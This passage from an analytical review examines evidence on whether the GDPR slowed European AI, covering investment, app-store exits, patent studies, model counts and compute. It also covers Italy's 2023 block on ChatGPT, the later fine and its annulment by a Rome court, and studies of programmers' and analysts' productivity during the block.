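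Another apparent mistake in the draft is its claim that joint deals between American and European investors became 37 percentage points more likely. The claim is based on a coefficient of 0.206 in a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and a coefficient of that size cannot raise a probability by more than about 8 percentage points. The latest abstract does not repeat the claim.

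### Apps that disappeared from Google Play

Start-ups might have launched as many products with less funding. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) counted products directly, following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. Around a third of all apps disappeared in the three quarters surrounding the start of the GDPR, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

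Users lost little when existing apps left, because those apps accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that nobody launched. Developers can rarely predict which app will succeed, so a fall in launches removes future hits as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Using figures like these, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps will be 32% lower in the long run.

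The study by Janßen and colleagues has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They conclude that the law reached developers everywhere, but one would also expect similar rates if the law had little to do with apps leaving.

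Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed another cause, that Google was clearing out its store. The decline began on 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, when 116,654 apps vanished. Another half a million had gone by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for several weeks and began to fall again on 19 May. Apple's store had no such collapse. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had lost nearly as many before. Apple had always removed neglected apps, partly by charging developers $99 a year, whereas Google charged $25 once and had let old apps accumulate for a decade.

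The Oxford researchers emphasize a technical standard that Google announced in December 2017, but its deadlines, in August and November 2018, came too late to explain the losses in spring. Google's removal of copied apps, and of apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy, is a more plausible cause. Janßen and colleagues had dismissed the privacy-policy removals because Google announced them in early 2017, but Google could still have been removing apps in 2018.

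Most of the evidence that the GDPR caused apps to leave the app store is equally consistent with a purge by the store's owner. Apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), and the apps that left had few users and had received few updates. An owner deleting neglected apps and apps without privacy policies would have produced the same pattern.

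The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. The Oxford critique compares the total number of apps on the two stores and doesn't address the fall in Apple's launches. On both stores, however, the fall began in the second half of 2017, and a maturing market could have caused some of it. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR clearly stopped some apps, but it is unlikely to have removed a third of those in Google's store.

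### AI start-ups, and firms with their own data

Few of the companies in these databases train their own models. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, surveyed commercial AI start-ups specifically. Training data and frequent model updates mattered most to start-ups that used neural networks (the family that includes language models) or ensemble methods (which combine the predictions of many models). Start-ups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely to have created a new post or moved resources to deal with the GDPR.

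One extra position is trivial for Google, but in a company of ten people it may take the place of an engineer. The law could plausibly slow small developers this way, although the survey does not measure whether anyone's models got worse. The survey also shows that the burden depends on where a company's customers are. Many American start-ups bear it too, so the funding studies may understate the effect on European ones.

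*Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2022) compares the effects of privacy law on large and small firms. In its economic model, firms either collect data from their own customers or buy it from other firms. A privacy law causes a share τ of the data a firm buys to be lost, so the firm has to pay for 1/(1 − τ) units to get one usable unit, or 1.25 units if τ is 0.2. Every firm loses, but firms that rely on data and have few customers of their own lose the most. If the law instead makes it harder for firms to collect data from their own customers, large and small firms lose about equally. Whether privacy law favours large companies therefore depends on whether it restricts buying data more than collecting it.

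California's CCPA mainly restricts trade in personal data by letting consumers stop the sale of theirs. Canayaz and colleagues tested its effect on "voice-AI firms", meaning companies that offer voice-controlled apps for Amazon's Alexa. They had profit figures for at most 381 of these firms, all publicly listed. After the law, the firms' annual profit as a percentage of assets was 1.59 points lower than at other firms in the same industries. It was up to 2.87 points lower for those with weak customer bases, while firms with strong customer bases did 4.46 points better than those with weak ones. An earlier version of the paper, Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2021), *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data*, found that firms with their own data also collected more new data than their competitors.

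The paper's weak point is its measure of a firm's own data. It has no direct information on this, so it uses the number of reviews for a firm's skills and their average star rating. When both are included in the same calculation, the star rating accounts for the whole effect and the number of reviews makes no difference. But a star rating measures how much customers like a product, so the result may only mean that firms with popular products did well. The effect was also strongest after the law came into force in January 2020, just before the pandemic changed how people shopped and ordered food. Comparing firms within industries removes some of the pandemic's influence, but not all.

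The result has little bearing on the quality of voice recognition, because Amazon supplies Alexa's speech technology and a company that offers a skill for ordering pizza does not need to train a speech model.

Still, other evidence suggests that privacy law favours large firms. Canayaz and colleagues cite research by Peukert and others on the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools. These suppliers all lost business after the GDPR, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share. In the cloud study, the estimated cost of data rose about twice as much for the smallest firms as for the largest. Google also develops frontier models, so a law that strengthens its position could leave the best models as good as before, or improve them, while making it harder for anyone else to catch up.

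### From funding to capability

Lost funding would have weakened the most capable models only if at least one of the missing start-ups had built a better one, or supplied ideas or tools to a company that did. Most of them were too small to train a frontier model at recent prices. In the April 2025 draft by Jia and colleagues, the median European round between 2014 and 2019 was $0.95 million, and 95% of rounds were below about $68 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The category of data-related start-ups is also very broad, with keywords such as "apps", "e-commerce" and "social media".

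A company that raised $1 million in 2018 might still have grown into a serious competitor, because leading language models cost far less to train then than they did five years later. The estimated loss of $1.58 billion a year would have paid for about fifteen training runs at GPT-4's price, but investors had been spreading their money over many small companies. There is little reason to think they would have concentrated it on a few developers of general-purpose models.

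The funding studies end in 2019, so they do not cover investment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The most important European case since then is Mistral AI, a developer of general-purpose models founded in Paris in 2023. Within weeks it raised €105 million in a round led by Lightspeed, an American fund. In September 2025 it raised another €1.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as lead investor. The GDPR applied throughout but did not deter American or European investors from backing a company that needed enormous amounts of text.

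One company's success does not show that the law has no effect on funding, since Mistral might have raised more without it or faced more European rivals. If the GDPR reduced Mistral's €1.7 billion round by 26%, the largest fall in the table above, the round would have been about €2.3 billion without the law. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, roughly twenty times what Mistral raised that September. Even on that estimate, the GDPR accounts for only a small part of the gap.

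## AI patents and major models in Europe after the GDPR

Several economists have counted AI patents to test whether the GDPR slowed European work on AI. One study estimates a fall of about 10%, another finds shifts of one or two percentage points between types of AI, and a third finds that European AI patents grew faster than American ones. Patents show where inventors have put their effort, but they are an imperfect guide to capability because firms patent many methods they never use and keep some of their best ones secret.

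### A 10% fall, dated from 2011

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, compared EU members with countries that have weaker privacy laws, covering 48 countries from 2000 to 2019. They counted patents at the American patent office, where foreign inventors also apply, using a dataset in which a machine-learning program had identified the AI patents. They report that after the "announcement" of the GDPR, EU countries produced on average 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the comparison would predict. This percentage is read directly from a coefficient of −0.108 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of 10.2%. The same approximation is less accurate for larger coefficients. For EU countries with very low scores for "indulgence", a measure of national culture, the paper reports an impossible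 103% fall in patents, and the correct figure is 64%.

Yoon and colleagues start the "after" period oddly early, in 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, gave its views on replacing the 1995 directive. The European Commission proposed the GDPR only in January 2012, and the law applied for less than two of the nine years they count as affected. They argue that inventors adapt as soon as they expect a rule. Some may have, but it is hard to believe that many engineers dropped projects in 2011 because of a law the Commission had not yet proposed.

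Other events at about the same time may also have affected European inventors. The euro debt crisis deepened in 2011. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), which American technology companies quickly funded. The study adjusts for GDP growth and national spending on research, which should remove some of the effect of the crisis but probably not much of the effect of the boom.

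Yoon and colleagues found no difference in trend between the two groups from 2003 to 2010, and a significant one in every later year except 2012. They also tried 2016 and 2018 as starting dates and found an effect each time, which they offer as reassurance. However, the estimate would be negative at all three dates if Europe had slowly fallen behind from about 2012 for any reason, so the result is good evidence of a gap but weak evidence that the GDPR caused it.

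The choice of comparison countries has a similar problem. Yoon and colleagues left out Japan, South Korea, Israel and Switzerland because their privacy laws are about as strict as the GDPR. This is sensible, but it removes several of the rich, research-heavy economies most like the EU's. They report that the result still holds when they exclude the most populous countries and those with the most patents.

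Yoon and colleagues focus on how culture changes the effect. AI patents rose relative to the comparison group in EU countries with low "power distance", where people do not readily accept unequal authority, but fell in those with high power distance. The GDPR's text is the same in both groups. Yoon and colleagues believe attitudes to rules explain the difference, but so could anything else that distinguishes countries such as Denmark from countries such as Romania.

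### A shift towards methods that need less data

A law that makes data more expensive should push inventors towards methods that need less of it. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, tested this with patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. They classed deep learning as data-intensive and included in their data-saving group systems that follow written rules, Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and update them with data, synthetic data, and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another. They compared applicants by how much they depended on EU markets, so an American company with many European customers counts as exposed to the law.

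After 2018, EU-based applicants increased their data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced their data-intensive patents by 1.5 points, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*. Martin and von Grafenstein add that EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1% and that American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents. Frey and colleagues also found that the GDPR reinforced the dominance of established companies.

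These effects look much smaller than the 10% that Yoon and colleagues estimate, but part of the difference may come from the units. A fall of 1.5 percentage points is a 10% fall from a starting level of 15%, but only a 2.5% fall from 60%. The periods also differ, because Frey and colleagues measure the change after the law began to apply, while Yoon and colleagues include seven earlier years in which Europe may have been falling behind for other reasons. But Yoon and colleagues also treat American companies as unaffected even if they have millions of European users, which would make their estimate too small.

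The two studies also count different things. Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI patent, and Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying one. The dataset that Yoon and colleagues used includes AI hardware and planning software, much of which needs no personal data. Comparing patents on data-intensive and data-saving methods is a better test of the GDPR's effect, because an American investment boom does not obviously explain why European firms would file more patents on data-saving methods.

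Still, transfer learning fits awkwardly in the data-saving group, because a firm that adapts an existing language model needs little data of its own but relies on the enormous amount used to train that model. If European firms increasingly built on large American models, they would appear in these figures to be saving data.

*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect on AI patents. A comparison of only five countries could easily miss an effect the size of the one Frey and colleagues report.

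### The claim that regulation explains 2% of the gap

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, is the most direct challenge to the idea that the GDPR held Europe back. It compares growth in European Patent Office applications between the EU and the United States around three packages of EU law, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

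| Applications to the European Patent Office | EU growth | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI, from 2016–20 to 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% |
| AI, "high quality" only | 126.7% | 104.9% |
| Privacy and security, from 2015–17 to 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Privacy and security, "high quality" only | 70.9% | 44.2% |

The AI figures were meant to test the effect of the AI Act, and they rely on a single year after the Commission proposed it in 2021. They still count against the view that the GDPR crippled European AI, since patent applications nearly doubled while it was in force. Part of the contrast with Yoon and colleagues' results may come from the choice of patent office, because companies tend to file first at home.

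The privacy figures have less to do with AI because they cover computer security and cryptography, for which the GDPR should have increased demand. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the EU's deficit becomes a lead among high-quality patents, but they define these as patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. This definition measures international teamwork as much as quality, and teams cross borders more easily in Europe because its countries are small.

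Tomić and Dragičević fitted a regression to 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and used it to divide the EU–US gap in research intensity (spending on research and development as a share of GDP) among six causes. Regulation accounted for 1.7% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51%, the mix of industries for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market size for 8%.

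The 1.7% figure measures regulation with an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that scores barriers to competition such as state ownership and licensing rules. It does not estimate the GDPR's effect, because a country could adopt or abolish the GDPR with hardly any change in its score. The calculation also holds venture capital and the mix of industries constant. If the GDPR deterred investors and kept software companies small, that damage would be counted under venture capital and industry mix, not regulation. The six shares add up to about 155% because, according to the paper, the causes overlap, so no share can be read as a fraction of the whole.

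The paper's description of the spending gap over time also conflicts with its own figures. Tomić and Dragičević describe a gradual widening from 0.82 percentage points of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, with no acceleration when any of the laws took effect. But their averages give a gap of 0.80 points for 2015–17 (2.78% for the United States and 1.98% for the EU) and 1.22 for 2019–22, so nearly all of the widening came after 2017. This does not show that the GDPR caused the widening, because European spending also rose, to 2.19%, while American spending rose much faster.

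Business research spending in digital services is a more useful measure for judging the GDPR, because a law about personal data should have done the most harm there. From 2010 to 2022, European companies in this sector spent between 15% and 18% as much on research as American ones, with no visible change when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe was already far behind in software before the GDPR, and on this measure it didn't fall further behind.

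### What firms report

Company surveys record obstacles that patents cannot show. In 2024, 52% of the German companies that answered Bitkom's survey said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in the previous two years. About half of these said it made it harder to train models with enough data. Among German firms in the information economy surveyed by the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim (ZEW), 24% said in 2024 that the law hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. More firms tried to use AI after ChatGPT appeared, so more would have met the obstacle even if it had not grown.

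*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses Germany's national innovation survey, which asks firms how much of their revenue comes from new products and whether data protection law has affected their innovation, for better or worse. The study compared firms that reported an effect with similar firms that did not, from 2011 to 2020. Total innovation did not change significantly, but the share of sales from incremental innovations (new to the firm but not to its market) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical ones (new to the market) fell by 0.9. For a firm with sales of €10 million, that is €180,000 more from incremental innovations and €90,000 less from radical ones.

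Blind and colleagues suggest that the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but used up resources they needed for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the incremental innovations were old products that firms had altered to comply with the law. Even firms that said the GDPR hampered them showed a rise in sales from incremental innovations, which suggests that they didn't value the increase much. A weakness of the design is that managers decided which group their firm belonged to. A firm that was already changing its digital products would be more likely to notice the law.

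There is some evidence that forcing companies to organise their data helps them with AI. Cao and Kretschmer (2026), in *Regulation as opportunity*, studied large American lenders and payment networks, and found that those with higher market shares in Europe had larger increases in revenue after the GDPR. They also had more standardised data and invested more in machine learning. But Martin and von Grafenstein note that the sample contains only 11 companies, all rich and free to use data under looser American rules at home. A company that is big in Europe is also likely to be successful for other reasons. The mechanism is plausible, since a bank has to find its customer records before it can delete them on request or train a model on them. But a sample of 11 American firms is too limited to show that this benefit outweighs the GDPR's drawbacks for an ordinary European firm.

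### The verdict of the 2026 review, and its authors' disagreement

Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has on balance done significant harm to European innovation. They base this on the agreement of many imperfect sources more than on any one estimate. They concede that studies measuring the size of an effect usually find a small one, but most of those studies end by about 2021, and small effects could build up if they persist. They judge that online advertising has suffered relatively little and that university research, particularly medical research, may have suffered most. Their overall conclusion is reasonable for the firms in these studies, but it concerns new products and the adoption of technology rather than capability.

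Martin and von Grafenstein propose different remedies because they disagree about the cause. Martin, a political scientist, thinks the law is too demanding. He would cut back the restrictions on collecting, using and sharing data, make clear that research exemptions fully cover companies, and reconsider whether purpose limitation and data minimisation suit present technology. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, thinks the law is already quite flexible but that people apply it badly. For example, the GDPR presumes that research, including private research, is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. He blames legal uncertainty and an extremely cautious compliance culture, especially in Germany, and would concentrate on clearer guidance and faster procedures.

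The surveys support part of von Grafenstein's diagnosis, since about 80% of German firms name legal uncertainty as a key challenge. But if national interpretation were the main problem, we would expect EU countries to differ widely, and the cloud study found no clear difference between those with strict and lenient regulators. Uncertainty is also hard to separate from a law built on broad principles. Six years after the GDPR took effect, most companies in the Bitkom survey said they had still not fully implemented it, which suggests that guidance alone would not be enough.

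### Counting models instead of patents

Patent counts can be very misleading about who builds the best AI. In the data that Frey and colleagues collected, Chinese universities account for 86% of all AI patents filed by universities and American ones for 3%, which understates the role of American universities in the field. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, describes an "emerging bipolar configuration" of the United States and China, and examines whether Europe is an independent pole, a partner or a follower. Europe's position is clearer in models than in patents.

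Stanford University's annual AI Index counts "notable" models using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for reasons such as high performance, heavy use or many citations. The 2025 edition counts 40 notable models released by American institutions in 2024, 15 by Chinese ones and three by European ones. The previous edition counted 61 American, 15 Chinese and 21 EU models for 2023. The GDPR was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the drop from 21 to three. With numbers this small, a few releases or a different definition of "notable" can greatly change Europe's position.

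The counts also assign models to the institution's home country, which is not always where people built them. Google DeepMind, which leads the development of Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, where nearly the same data protection law applies. Researchers at Meta's laboratory in Paris did much of the work on the first Llama language model, released in 2023. European data protection law evidently did not stop people from doing advanced research in Europe, but Europe lacks companies of its own that can pay for the largest models.

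Mistral AI is the main exception, but even its best models have trailed the most capable ones. When it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it reported that the model ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers. In 2026 American companies still had the most capable models overall, and the strongest open models were Chinese.

Chinese developers overtook European ones after the PIPL, China's counterpart to the GDPR, came into force. A country can therefore have a demanding data protection statute and still produce models close to the frontier. This does not show that the GDPR is harmless, because the Chinese authorities may well enforce the PIPL less strictly against AI developers.

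### Whether the worldwide trend slowed after 2018

There is no sign that AI progress slowed after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, though one might expect a slowdown if the law had seriously restricted the most capable models anywhere. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. It also found that, as methods improved, the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

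Developers did not run short of text either. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion in 2024, fifty times as many.

Capability is harder to compare before and after 2018, because researchers have replaced most tests as models mastered them. One of the longest series comes from METR, an American research organisation that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The series starts after the GDPR took effect, so it cannot show whether the trend changed then, but such rapid growth makes it unlikely that the field stalled.

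A steady trend rules out a large slowdown but not a small one. If the law delayed every frontier model by three months, the models would still improve at the same rate, and the trend line would shift three months later. At METR's pace, three months is less than half the doubling time, so the shift would be hard to see among models that scatter around the trend.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

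The best-known official diagnosis is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi blames regulation, including the GDPR, as well as fragmented markets, scarce capital and expensive energy. As Yoon and colleagues note, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the GDPR's costs had cut the profits of small European technology firms by up to 12%. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels Effect", argued the same year that Europe does not have to choose between digital regulation and innovation. She attributes its lag to an incomplete single market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent.

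Capital is the most obvious of these. The AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, one of the largest totals in Europe. This difference is more than twentyfold, far larger than any effect the venture funding studies attribute to the GDPR. Private investment is not the only factor, however. China's total was only $9 billion, though this excludes much of what the state and large companies spent.

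Much of the American money buys compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about a tenth for Europe and everyone else. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while Elon Musk's xAI had already built a cluster of 100,000 slightly older ones in 2024. Even with unlimited access to personal data, a European developer still could not train a model on that scale. European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi.

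The evidence on talent is less clear. Tomić and Dragičević argue that any brain drain runs from the United States to Europe, because inventors living in the United States contribute more to European companies' AI patents than inventors living in Europe contribute to American companies'. But patent files record where an inventor lives, not where they came from. A French researcher who moves to California and joins OpenAI counts as an American inventor, so the measure misses the people who would make up a brain drain from Europe. Even by this measure, the net flow towards Europe shrank from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

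Most of these handicaps are older than the GDPR. In 2017 Europe already had no equivalent of Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whose profits and data centres later supported much of the development of frontier models. The GDPR could still have made the handicaps worse, and it partly overlaps with them. Draghi complains that member states apply it inconsistently, so a start-up that expands from France to Germany may face a second interpretation of the same rules. Economists would class this as market fragmentation, although data protection law is partly responsible.

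## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted alone against OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy for four weeks, then brought it back with new notices and forms. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

### The emergency order

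On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports led the Garante to open an inquiry, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president issued an emergency order without first convening the other members, who ratified it on 8 April.

The Garante gave four main grounds for its order, *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which the website Diffchecker hosts in English translation. OpenAI had not told its users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data. It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's answers were sometimes wrong, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13. The legal basis mattered most for AI development,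 because a company can add a notice or an age check within days but cannot easily replace the data behind a finished model.

The Garante imposed a "temporary limitation" on OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, with criminal penalties for ignoring it. The order did not tell OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter. Taken literally, the order also covered people in Italy who had never used ChatGPT but whose posts OpenAI had scraped. If a model's weights can contain personal data, as the EDPB later accepted, OpenAI arguably should have stopped running the model for everyone. It kept the model running elsewhere, and the Garante did not object.

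### What OpenAI changed

After a video meeting with OpenAI on 5 April, the Garante set nine conditions in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. The table combines the two conditions about notices.

| The Garante's condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining the training to users and non-users, with a link at sign-up | Published a notice and made its privacy policy easier to find |
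| A form for objecting to training on data obtained from third parties | Offered a form throughout the EU |
| A tool for correcting false personal data or, if that was impossible, erasing it | Offered erasure, saying that it could not yet make corrections |
| Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way for users to object to training on their chats | Offered an opt-out to all European users |
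| An age gate for users in Italy | Added an age check |

OpenAI restored access on 28 April (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023). It still had to produce a plan for stricter age verification and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

None of the conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain a model. The Garante had objected to the legal basis for training in general, but it told OpenAI to change that basis only for users' data. For people whose data OpenAI had scraped, it required only a notice and tools to object to the use of their data or request its correction or erasure. The block therefore cut off Italians' access to ChatGPT for four weeks but did not make the model less capable.

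Objections could shrink the training data for later models, but the effect was probably tiny. ThePrint reported that the form required detailed personal information and prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed the person's data. Few people are likely to go to that trouble, and one person's posts are a negligible part of a model's training text.

*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, a paper in the London School of Economics repository, calls the ban a "flawed regulatory endeavour" because regulators failed to understand what is distinctive about the technology. The accuracy condition supports this criticism, because personal data is hard to correct or delete once a developer has trained a model on it. The criticism is weaker for notices and age checks, which hardly depend on how a model works. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits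 the Garante with forcing real product changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, inform people properly, set up age verification or run the information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

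The Garante's finding on training was narrower than its accusation in 2023. It found that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis before it started processing personal data. A developer could avoid this violation by assessing and documenting its legitimate interest in advance, perhaps without removing anything from its dataset. Even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have established that training on scraped personal data is unlawful.

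The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), is based on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU office leads cross-border cases. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so each national authority can act for its own territory. OpenAI had no recognised EU office when the Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU office.

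The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only its files on continuing violations. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The EDPB had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude completed ones. The judge added that an authority cannot determine whether it has the power to act by first deciding what kind of violation occurred. The court annulled the decision on this point and did not examine OpenAI's other arguments, including those about its legal basis.

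The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls the annulment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. A company can now take a case away from a national authority by getting an office elsewhere in the EU recognised before the final decision. OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence of the gaming alleged in the title of PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI told the court that it had founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order and more than a year before the fine.

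Just after the ruling, the Garante said it could not assess whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. Those reasons became available on 28 May 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch as of March 2026.

### Programmers during the block

OpenAI cut off all of Italy at once while neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate how losing ChatGPT affected its users. Two teams studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results within three weeks of the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), and replaced them with a larger analysis in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers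 for much longer in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| Study | Users in all countries | Italy compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Software releases fell by about 50% among users with an affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant overall change in output |
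| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output fell by 6.4% during the block |

The 50% figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of software that others can download, by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The chance that such a user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their overall activity did not change significantly, and by the third working day there was no clear effect on releases. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had briefly lost time looking for ways round the block.

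The revised version measures output by whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. For less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of doing so rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%. The effect peaked two days into the working week and then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. But they tested many outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely. After they correct for this, the rise in accepted code remains clear, but the rise in output is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

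Bonabi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about beginners, whose output gained the most from ChatGPT in their data. They argue that four days are too few to judge its value, because programmers plan, write, test and revise code over weeks. Their longer study period is an advantage, but it also leaves more time for something else to change in Italy. Their regression, which uses the weeks before the block as a baseline, found that the number of new programming languages people used fell by 8.4% during the block, and that code reviews, discussions and similar exchanges rose by 9.6% after it ended. If access to ChatGPT were the only cause, these exchanges should have returned to their old level after the block, not risen above it. More Italians may have started using ChatGPT after the publicity, or the increase may have been unrelated to the block.

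Neither team could see which programmers had used ChatGPT before the block, so their averages include many people who lost nothing. Some people could also get around the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available. These factors probably made the measured effects smaller than the effects of losing AI tools completely.

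These studies measure the effects of losing access to a model, not a loss of machine learning capability. The figures also describe the ChatGPT of early 2023. A similar block would probably disrupt programmers' work more today because they rely on AI for much more of it.

### Analysts and share prices

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the block, according to software that detects AI-written text. They also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. This comparison is a strong design because news about the company should affect both groups.

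The effect they report on share prices is harder to believe. Their earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI underperformed those with low exposure by around 9% during the block. But a share price reflects many years of expected profits. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value (1/180) if it earned nothing for a month, so the 9% gap cannot plausibly measure what companies lost by going without ChatGPT for four weeks. Investors may have feared a permanent ban or stricter rules, or other news may have affected these companies at the same time.

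### DeepSeek and developers without an EU office

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular worldwide, told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market because the company had failed to engage with the GDPR.

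OpenAI had no recognised EU office in 2023 either, but it had begun selling subscriptions that February and had good reason to want European customers. On 3 April, the first working day after the block began, it wrote to the Garante to offer a meeting. The Garante also set conditions for return for the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot it had blocked in February 2023. According to a later Garante decision, these included a new privacy policy and age gates. Blocking a service gives an authority bargaining power only over a developer that wants to keep its users in that country.

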